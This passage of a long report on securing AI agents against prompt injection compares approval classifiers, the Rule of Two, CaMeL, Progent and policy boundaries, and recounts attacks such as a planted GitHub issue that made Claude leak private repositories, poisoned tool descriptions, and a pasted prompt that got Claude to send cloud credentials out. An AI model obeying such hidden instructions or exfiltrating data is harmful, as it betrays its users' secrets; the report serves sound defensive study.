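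The system's predictions matched the participants' decisions 85.1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the system gave only high-confidence predictions, but a product would then have to ask the user about the large share of decisions left open. For people with no recorded decisions, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and a history of one to four queries improved it considerably.

At 85 percent accuracy, an assistant that makes twenty such decisions a day gets three wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often allowed too much or too little, and a system that learns to predict their decisions will reproduce those mistakes. A system trained on the decisions of Claude Code users who approve 97 percent of requests could reach 97 percent accuracy by approving everything. Prediction seems more useful for matters of preference, such as whether a travel site may have someone's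 home address, than for detecting attacks.

### A model checking a model

An automated approver is itself a model, so an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the approver. Parkinson and colleagues raise this in general terms, and OpenAI concedes it. Human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI is also sceptical of relying on filters that screen incoming text. A well-made injection can read like an ordinary message from a colleague, and a filter must then detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

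In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode missed. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to use a small program to download model files before it runs the tests. The download looks like a normal part of the job, but the program steals data. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which rest on an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned.

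The laboratories reply that the approver is one layer among several. Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will miss something and says defences should therefore overlap. The defences OpenAI lists include monitoring, sandboxing, outside testing and confirmation before consequential actions. If a probe and a classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get past both.

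The dangerous commands that auto mode misses may well be harder for people to recognize too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes also fail together when an attacker tricks the user into making the request. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded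 that only limits on what the agent could reach would have prevented this.

### Approving an email to a customer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, and approving an email to a customer is a different task. Anthropic points out that developers can usually judge a command, while an office worker shouldn't have to. But the salesperson is the expert on an email to Acme, because she knows which price Acme may see and whether she has promised a discount. A classifier probably lacks that information.

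She can also see what she is approving. The threat that players of the browser game missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7 percent of the time. Its name looks harmless, but it runs a damaging script stored in another file. With an email, the approval screen can show her the recipient and the full text. Checking ten emails a day at fifteen seconds each takes her two and a half minutes, whereas a programmer may face hundreds of requests. Mistakes are also harder to repair, because she can't take back an email that Acme has read.

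Classifiers are harder to apply to email than to coding. Claude Code's classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted by default, so it can treat company data sent anywhere else as suspicious. Sales emails always go elsewhere and often contain prices. Blocking all of them would make the assistant useless, while allowing all of them would offer no protection. The classifier would have to account for which information each customer may receive.

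The reasons for dropping constant approval in programming are therefore weaker for customer email. The salesperson needn't approve the Gmail search or the routine Slack post, which would leave her more attention for checking messages to customers. If the assistant began sending several hundred follow-ups a day, she would presumably start approving those without reading them, too.

OpenAI still relies on its users for some of this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises them to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid telling an agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. Anthropic is asking less of its users. When it introduced its agent for office work in the *Cowork* announcement, it promised that Claude would ask before any significant action. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro,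 Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The test results published with the auto mode announcement cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how often auto mode would send a customer an email that the user would have stopped.

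## The case for limits that hold when the model is deceived

A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous emails is inadequate against attackers, who can send as many as they like and change the wording each time, though it would be good enough if such emails arrived by accident. If each attempt is independent, a hundred emails have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, therefore calls 99 percent a failing grade in application security. He argues that nobody would accept a one percent failure rate in a defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which someone inserts database commands into a web form.

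Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can learn from the ones that work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that does this. They found that filters that stop a fixed set of attacks often do much worse against it, while some limits on what the agent may do remained effective.

Willison and the researchers who design such limits assume the model will sometimes obey the attacker, so they want the rest of the system to keep the damage small when it does.

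### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest limit is on which tools an agent can have at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a secret, encounter an instruction to leak it, and comply. Even a tool that loads an image from the web can send information out, as can a link the agent shows to a person, if the address contains the stolen data and the person clicks.

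Vendors have usually fixed such vulnerabilities by blocking the ways data can leave their own product. That doesn't work when a user combines tools from several makers, because no single maker sees the combination. Connectors to services such as Gmail and Slack give agents all three capabilities by default, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). Gmail alone can provide all three, since the inbox is private, anyone can send email to it, and the account can send email out.

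Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that leak nothing. This matters for Salesforce, where an attacker may want to alter a deal without stealing anything.

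Here is how the sales assistant fares with different tools:

| Tools in one session | Untrusted text | Private data | Changes or sends something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Gmail | Yes | Yes | No | Within both limits |
| Read and send Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks both |
| Read Gmail, update Salesforce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the Rule of Two; completes the trifecta only if outsiders can see the record |
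| Read Gmail, post to Slack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the Rule of Two; completes the trifecta if an outsider reads the channel or a colleague clicks a planted link |
| Read and update Salesforce, post to Slack | Only if records contain outsiders' text | Yes | Yes | Within the Rule of Two until a lead from the website form enters the records |

The assistant's ordinary job therefore breaks the rule. Meta describes three fixes for a similar email assistant. The first is to accept mail only from trusted senders, but this assistant's job is to read mail from customers like Acme. The second is to remove its access to private data, which would leave it with nothing to work on. The third is to restrict what goes out. Here, the developer would remove Gmail's sending tool, have the salesperson approve each Salesforce update, and either have her approve the Slack post too or limit it to one channel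 without outsiders and strip out links.

The rule applies to a session, meaning one context window, so the developer could also split the job between two sessions. One would read the email and return a single word, such as "accepted" or "declined", and the other would update Salesforce without receiving the email. If the first session returned a free-text summary instead, the summary could carry the attacker's words into the second.

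Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't prevent false statements in the agent's answer, and it fails if a person approves an action without reading it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops the split-session idea into a full system. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023 that uses two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to an address in some notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead.

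CaMeL closes the gap by having the privileged model write its plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from. For the salesperson's request about Acme, the program might look like this (simplified, with illustrative tool names):

```python
email = search_gmail(sender="acme.com", about="contract")
reply = query_quarantined_llm(
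    "Has Acme accepted the contract?", email,
    output_schema=Literal["accepted", "declined", "unclear"])
note = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Summarise the reply in one sentence", email,
    output_schema=str)
if reply == "accepted":
    update_salesforce(deal="Acme", stage="Contract accepted")
    send_slack(channel="#sales", message=note)
```

Suppose Acme's email again contains the hidden request to forward five pricing messages to an outside address.

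1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the salesperson's request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't seen the email, and no line of the program sends mail.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the result in `email`. It attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, recording that the text came from outside and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, including the hidden request. Assume the request deceives it completely. It still can't forward anything, because it has no tools, and its first answer has to be one of three words. The attacker can at most make it choose the wrong one.
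4. Its second answer, `note`, is free text, so the attacker could dictate it. The interpreter gives `note` the same labels as the email it came from.
5. Before the Salesforce update runs, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. The privileged model wrote both arguments itself, so a policy that looks only at arguments lets the call through. But the email decided whether this line ran at all, and a deceived quarantined model could get the deal marked as accepted when Acme had declined.
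6. Before the Slack post runs, the policy compares the people allowed to read `note` with the members of the channel. If they are all colleagues, the post goes ahead. If another customer's staff are in the channel, the interpreter blocks the post or asks the salesperson.

The pricing messages don't leak because no step in the program fetches or sends them. If she had asked the assistant to reply to an address given in the email, the program would have included a sending step, and the attacker could have supplied the address. A policy would then use the address's label to decide whether to send the message. In Willison's example, the system sends messages to known addresses immediately but asks the user to approve unknown ones.

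In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the guarantee precisely as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select an existing branch of the program but can't add one. As a second layer, the policies restrict the data passed to each call.

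The "other trusted information" includes tool descriptions. Trusting them is a large assumption on a platform where they come from many outside companies, because a poisoned description would reach the privileged model directly. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL judges each call by itself, using the information available at that moment, which makes it awkward to express a rule about a sequence of calls, such as a limit on discounts per day. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, such as exceptions that redirect a program. It recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

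Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious failure when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, inside its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It requires the agents at both ends to cooperate, which is a problem for connectors. The Next Web reports that roughly two in five Claude connectors call other AI services in turn.

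### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's ordinary loop in place and put a list of rules between it and its tools. The rules can refer to a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. For the Acme request, the list might read, in simplified notation:

```text
allow search_gmail      when sender matches "@acme.com"
allow update_salesforce when deal == "Acme"
allow send_slack        when channel == "#sales"
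```

Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. If a deceived agent tries to forward the pricing messages, it gets an error because no rule covers sending mail.

Nobody could write such a list for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent has read anything else. The model can also revise the list as the agent works, since the agent may learn only halfway through which Slack account it should write to. But an attacker could exploit these revisions, for example by using an email to get the model to add a rule that allows sending mail.

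Progent therefore checks each revision with an SMT solver, a program that can establish whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy forbade. If a revision changes the Slack rule to allow either #sales or a channel shared with Acme, the solver finds a call that P′ allows and P doesn't, and the revision has to wait for approval. Removing one permission while adding another also counts as an expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It holds however thoroughly an email has deceived the model that writes the rules.

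The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that whoever approves expansions chooses well. The second assumption is hard to meet because legitimate and malicious expansions both come from text the agent reads. In the main example in *Progent*, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in a colleague's email, so it legitimately needs permission to read more mail and post to Slack. A later email asks it to forward the inbox, and the approver has to refuse that expansion after accepting the first.

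On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, only 6 percent of revisions were expansions, so the approver would rarely be interrupted. But in their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. With every expansion approved, the solver's check prevents nothing, so this result measures how well the model writes rules. A human reviewer reduced successful attacks to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer was alert to security and would refuse any malicious address.

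Progent also leaves some attacks out of scope. An attacker who stays within the rules can still make the assistant enter a false value in the Acme deal or post a misleading message in #sales. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on complete and correct policies, and warns that a poisoned tool result could loosen them during an update. The solver's check prevents this loosening only if someone is there to refuse the update.

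### Enforcement at a trusted tool boundary

A Progent rule can stop a Salesforce search, but it doesn't change what the search returns. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) propose a boundary that controls both the calls an agent makes and the data it gets back. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE).

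The boundary sits between the agent and the application and holds the application's credential. Suppose the sales assistant requests the Acme deal from Salesforce. The platform identifies the calling agent to the boundary, so the agent can't impersonate another. A connector, which in OBPE is trusted code at the boundary, translates the call into an operation on a particular kind of record with named fields. The boundary then applies two policies. The first, set by the person responsible for the Salesforce data, limits what any agent may do. The second can narrow that limit for the sales assistant but never widen it. Under these policies, the boundary denies the call, holds it for an outside decision, or permits it, perhaps with a narrower query. Before the model reads Salesforce's response, the boundary removes records and fields the assistant shouldn't see and masks sensitive values.

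If the boundary strips the price field from every response, the model never receives the lowest acceptable price. It therefore can't post that price in a shared Slack channel, even if it tries to follow an emailed instruction to do so.

Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules doesn't affect the outcome, that the agent's policy can't exceed the owner's, and that a removed field is absent from the response in question. The proofs assume that every call and response passes through the boundary, that the connector describes each operation and field correctly, and that the boundary denies any query it can't narrow safely. No proof can show that the owner chose the right limit for the agent's policy.

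The paper avoids claiming that the agent can't work out a hidden value. In four trials, the agent gave a protected email address it had never seen by guessing it from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, the boundary hid the addresses in a masked email field, but the agent could still search the field and report how many records matched: two for "@partner", one for "yara", and one for "singh". The released prototype also can't resume a call after a person approves it, though the production version reportedly can.

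### How much work the limits prevent

OBPE has the most detailed figures. Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks on simulated versions of the business applications Jira and ServiceNow, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared agents that had only data-handling rules in their prompts with agents that also had the boundary.

| | Prompt rules only | With the boundary |
|---|---|---|
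| Protected data reached the model or the answer, or a forbidden change went through | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work without a leak or forbidden change | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The 18-point fall in the second row overstates the loss of legitimate work. Twelve of the 71 tasks involved requests that the policy denies or holds, and none counted as done when the boundary was on. The agents completed 71.7 percent of the 54 tasks in which the boundary altered the query or the response. They completed 90 percent of the five tasks that were supposed to pass through unchanged, but five tasks are too few to show how often the boundary would interfere with ordinary work.

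*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent and SecureClaw, a rival defence, each completed 59 of the same 97. A competitor ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own setup, so the adaptation may explain part of the 30-task gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried five models with multi-CaMeL and found that the loss in task completion shrinks as models improve and is modest for the strongest. This is to be expected, since the system relies on a model to write a correct program in advance.

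Shi and colleagues report that task success is only marginally lower with Progent, if at all, than without a defense. Most of their tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Open-ended requests

The most common objection is that people give agents vague requests, such as "Read Acme's email and deal with it", which can't become a program until someone has read the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks also succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to whatever the agent reads, and they note that typical use tends toward such requests.

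One reply is to write longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan has to cover what might appear. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. So a plan can handle considerable uncertainty, but untrusted text can influence the choice made at every branch.

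Another reply is to accept the restriction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This may be tolerable for the sales assistant, because checking for a reply and updating a deal is the same job every day. For the vague request, the assistant could show the salesperson Acme's email and wait for a new instruction, which the privileged model could act on because it came from her. She would lose some of the convenience of having an assistant.

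### Rules for thousands of tools

Somebody also has to write the policies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. CaMeL's designers concede that users must specify and maintain its policies. Willison, after two decades in application security, writes that he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system, and he is nervous about any defence that requires ordinary users to think about policies.

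Many tools don't specify the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a measurement of 100 popular open-source MCP servers in which only 234 of 1,856 tools did. Without that specification, a boundary can't identify which field holds the price, and a model planning in advance has to guess what the tool will return.

The number of tools matters less if the system blocks any action that no rule allows. A missing rule then prevents some legitimate work but doesn't create a vulnerability. The sales assistant also needs rules for only a handful of tools, and a model can draft them, as in Progent. This argument is fairly convincing for rules about calls but weaker for OBPE's connectors, because a wrong description of a field silently disables the protection, and somebody has to update the descriptions as the application changes.

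### Labels that spread

Labels can also become too restrictive as they accumulate. Anything that comes from Acme's email inherits its restrictions, and a value made from several sources inherits the restrictions of every source. A sales forecast that draws on fifty customers' emails would carry fifty sets of restrictions, and under a strict policy perhaps nobody could receive it. If the interpreter also labels everything that happens inside an `if` whose condition depends on an email, most of a long program soon carries labels.

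Designers can slow the spread of untrusted labels by limiting how much information untrusted answers can carry. A choice among three words carries less than two bits, so a company might reasonably remove its label, though it wouldn't do so for a free-text summary. In other cases, somebody has to decide when to lift a restriction, which security engineers call declassification. The CaMeL paper says this is hard to do without asking users for approval so often that they tire of it.

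All of these systems therefore still need human approval at some point. CaMeL needs it for an unknown recipient, Progent for a wider policy, and OBPE for a call on hold. They can request it less often than a product that needs consent for every action, and each request can be about a specific change. Nobody is there to approve actions during background tasks, so Meta is researching whether a second model could do it. That model would have the same weakness as Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers.

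## How often instructions hidden in tools take over an agent

CaMeL, Progent and similar systems block some legitimate work every day, while attacks may be rare. Whether they are worth that disruption depends largely on how often hidden instructions get past a model protected only by its training and some filters. Anthropic has grounds for confidence, since the attack success rates it publishes have fallen considerably in a year. Willison replies that attackers can keep trying, an argument that relies on a different number from the same kind of test.

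### Three places to hide an instruction

To hide an instruction in data that a tool returns, as in Acme's email, an attacker only needs a way to write something the agent will later read, not an account with the company or the platform. AI companies train models to give such text less authority than the user's request, but the boundary is hard to learn because ordinary messages also contain instructions that are usually harmless, such as a customer asking the sales assistant to copy a lawyer into the next message.

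Tool poisoning works because models are supposed to follow tool descriptions. A legitimate description may include instructions to run another tool first or to format an argument a certain way, so a model can't treat the whole text as mere information. An attacker can add an instruction to copy a private file into an extra argument. This can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because its description is already in the context when the model decides how to use every other tool. The attack takes more work than sending an email, since the attacker has to publish a server or take one over, and somebody then has to connect it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, note that MCP doesn't require clients to check the descriptions they receive, and five of the seven clients they tested didn't.

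The third method needs a large catalogue. If two connectors can both create a contact, the model chooses between them mostly by their descriptions, and a toolmaker can write one that claims its tool is the official or most reliable choice. Where the agent finds tools by search, a description full of words users tend to type may also rank higher. The chosen tool receives whatever the model puts in its arguments, which for the sales assistant could be a customer's name, address and deal. Such a description may contain only advertising and no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

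Huang and colleagues score this last threat at 10 out of 50, the lowest of any they list for the model itself, partly because they assume that it affects individual users. That assumption seems wrong for a shared catalogue, where one description competes in every customer's searches. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues on several models in a single client, but there is little public evidence on how well the method works when thousands of tools compete.

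### The GitHub issue

The best-known demonstration of the first route used GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the firm's researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue to access private repositories.

Researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game, then connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's own MCP server. They opened an issue on the game, as any outsider could have done, with instructions for any agent that read it. The account's user asked Claude, running Claude 4 Opus, only to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code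 change) on the public game. Anyone on the internet could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped this attack. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. The GitHub server worked correctly. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server acts through the user's account, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this single connector combines all three elements of the lethal trifecta.

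Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, and instead proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack at the first private repository, whatever instructions the issue contained. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer could write this one in an afternoon. The equivalent rule for the sales assistant would limit it to one customer per session.

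GitHub changed the server anyway. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. This protects the most valuable thing an attacker might steal, but the scanner would presumably have let the salary through. In December, GitHub (2025) added automatic content cleaning, which is on by default, and an optional "lockdown mode". According to GitHub's documentation, lockdown mode lets the agent see issues and comments in public repositories only if their writers have permission to change the code. The demonstration would fail in this mode because the outsider's issue would never reach the model. But a project that wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public can't use the setting, because it hides the reports.

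Lockdown mode later turned out to have a bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes how, when several people shared one copy of the server, it kept checking permissions with the first person's credentials. The result could therefore be wrong for everyone else, and Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that some of these errors would pass an outsider's text to the model. The flaw affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1. Limits in ordinary code can fail too, but a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, while nobody can yet do the same for a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a well-written issue.

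### Two connectors in ChatGPT

A test of ChatGPT combined the first two routes. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* concerns Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT works alone for ten minutes or more, searching the sources a user has connected. As a precaution, OpenAI had ChatGPT reject any user-built connector that did not offer exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". These connectors therefore gave the agent no tool that could openly change or delete anything.

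The blogger built a connector that met the rule, named it Remote Matrix, and had it record every query it received. He connected it to ChatGPT alongside Linear, which software teams use to track tasks and bugs, and asked for a table of all open issues. He had planted instructions in some of the Linear tickets and in the Remote Matrix tool's description. The description included a harmless request to write queries like a caveman. ChatGPT began to do so, which showed that the description was steering it. It also sent Remote Matrix confidential details from the Linear tickets. One query combined the name of a live service with credentials for it that ChatGPT had collected from several tickets.

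During the test, one ticket accidentally still contained an instruction he had written months earlier for a different agent, and ChatGPT seemed to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message. Planted text can stay in a company's records for a long time and affect agents its author didn't intend to target.

The post reports no patch. It recommends not connecting sensitive and untrusted sources in the same research task, and watching the panel where ChatGPT lists what it sends. OpenAI limited the damage by allowing only searching and fetching, so the agent couldn't delete a ticket in Remote Matrix or send mail through it. But every search still sends text to whoever runs the connector. OpenAI's documentation had said that ChatGPT may use information from one source in its queries to another. OpenAI later added a check for conversation data going to third parties, which addresses this kind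 of leak, but it hasn't published how often the check catches one.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a comparable flaw called EchoLeak. It let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

### Tests of poisoned descriptions

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, and researchers usually publish the successful ones. Huang and colleagues tried to be more systematic. In November 2025 they connected seven MCP clients to their own malicious server and tried four poisoned tools on each. One was designed to make the agent read secret files, one to record everything the user did, one to show a link with a disguised destination, and one to download and run a script. For each combination of client and tool, they made an ordinary request, such as adding two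 numbers, and judged whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded or failed.

| Client | Model | Read files | Record activity | Disguised link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failed | Partial | Failed | Failed |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failed | Failed | Partial | Failed |
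| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Grok model | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Failed | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default settings | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Five of the 28 attacks succeeded outright and seven succeeded in part. Huang and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. All five outright successes were in Cursor and Cline, neither of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 exclusively. None of the 12 attacks on the three clients that ran only that model fully succeeded. Many of the failures also occurred because the model refused, with no protection in the client, and two of the disguised links failed because a text terminal can't display them.

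The verdicts sometimes overstate or understate the risk. Claude Desktop gets a "partial" for the recording tool because a user could still have asked Claude to run it, but a user's request is hardly an attack. Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to, so that column may reflect obedience to users more than the effect of hidden instructions. The paper also gives only one verdict for each pairing, and a success rate would need many repeated trials.

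In the study, when a client showed an approval window, the stolen text was often in it but to the right of the visible area, so the user had to scroll sideways to find it. This fault is in the client and is fairly easy to fix there, but better training of the model wouldn't repair it.

MCPTox, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues summarize, tested tool poisoning at a larger scale. It ran 20 agents through 1,312 malicious cases, generated from three attack templates and 353 genuine tools on 45 live MCP servers. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3 percent of cases. An attack could also fail without a refusal if the model ignored the poisoned description or followed its instructions incorrectly. Both models are now far out of date, but the results still show that descriptions from real servers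 give attackers plenty to imitate, and that models of that period almost never recognized the attack as one.

Few studies have tried to count poisoned tools in circulation. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 open-source servers, or about 104. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a figure of 22 percent from the security vendor OX Security, but that is a share of servers OX had already flagged as suspicious. Neither figure measures how many people connected the servers or how many agents followed the hidden instructions.

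### One attempt or a hundred

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. An attack with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, so two laboratories could truthfully report 1 percent and 63 percent for equally vulnerable models.

Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, measures both. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the firm's strongest attacks on that 2025 model had a 4.7 percent chance of success on one attempt and a 63 percent chance within 100 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes newer results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The last column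 below shows what each one-attempt rate would become over 100 independent attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than they would be if attempts were independent, and the gap is large for a hundred attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks always succeed in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never succeed in the other 95. The average success rate is then 5 percent whether the attacker makes one attempt per scenario or a hundred, because repeating an attack never changes the result. Real models are somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

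Repeated attempts gain an attacker little against most assistants, but the first or second email may be enough to take over one of the vulnerable few. A benchmark average doesn't show which group a company's sales assistant belongs to, so the company would have to test that assistant with its own tools and instructions.

### What the laboratories report

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks from 2024, used to be the standard measure, and researchers still use it to compare defences. Its stock attacks are now too well known to distinguish between the best models, and a low attack success rate on them is weak evidence that a model would resist new attacks. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, now use tests with strong or adaptive attackers and a stated number of attempts instead.

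On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 5.9 percent against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0 percent, hardly better than GPT-5.5. Schneier notes from the card that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models do best, and a rival might have chosen other attacks. But an outside firm designed the benchmark, and a tenfold difference is hard to explain by the choice of attacks alone.

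The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and its headline suggests the problem may be solved for browser agents. By the usual statistical rule, zero successful attacks in 129 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. The result also concerns web pages in Anthropic's own software, so it is weaker evidence about a Salesforce connector in another company's software.

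Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported injection test. The tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the products should do better. According to the card's summary, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings. These results don't cover Anthropic's newest models, which it released in November according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

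Developers may use a cheaper model than Opus, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic built for quick, repetitive work like much of what a sales assistant does. It resists hidden instructions better than any earlier Haiku, but less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of the remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, so an agent that only calls tools may be nearly as secure with Haiku as with the more expensive models.

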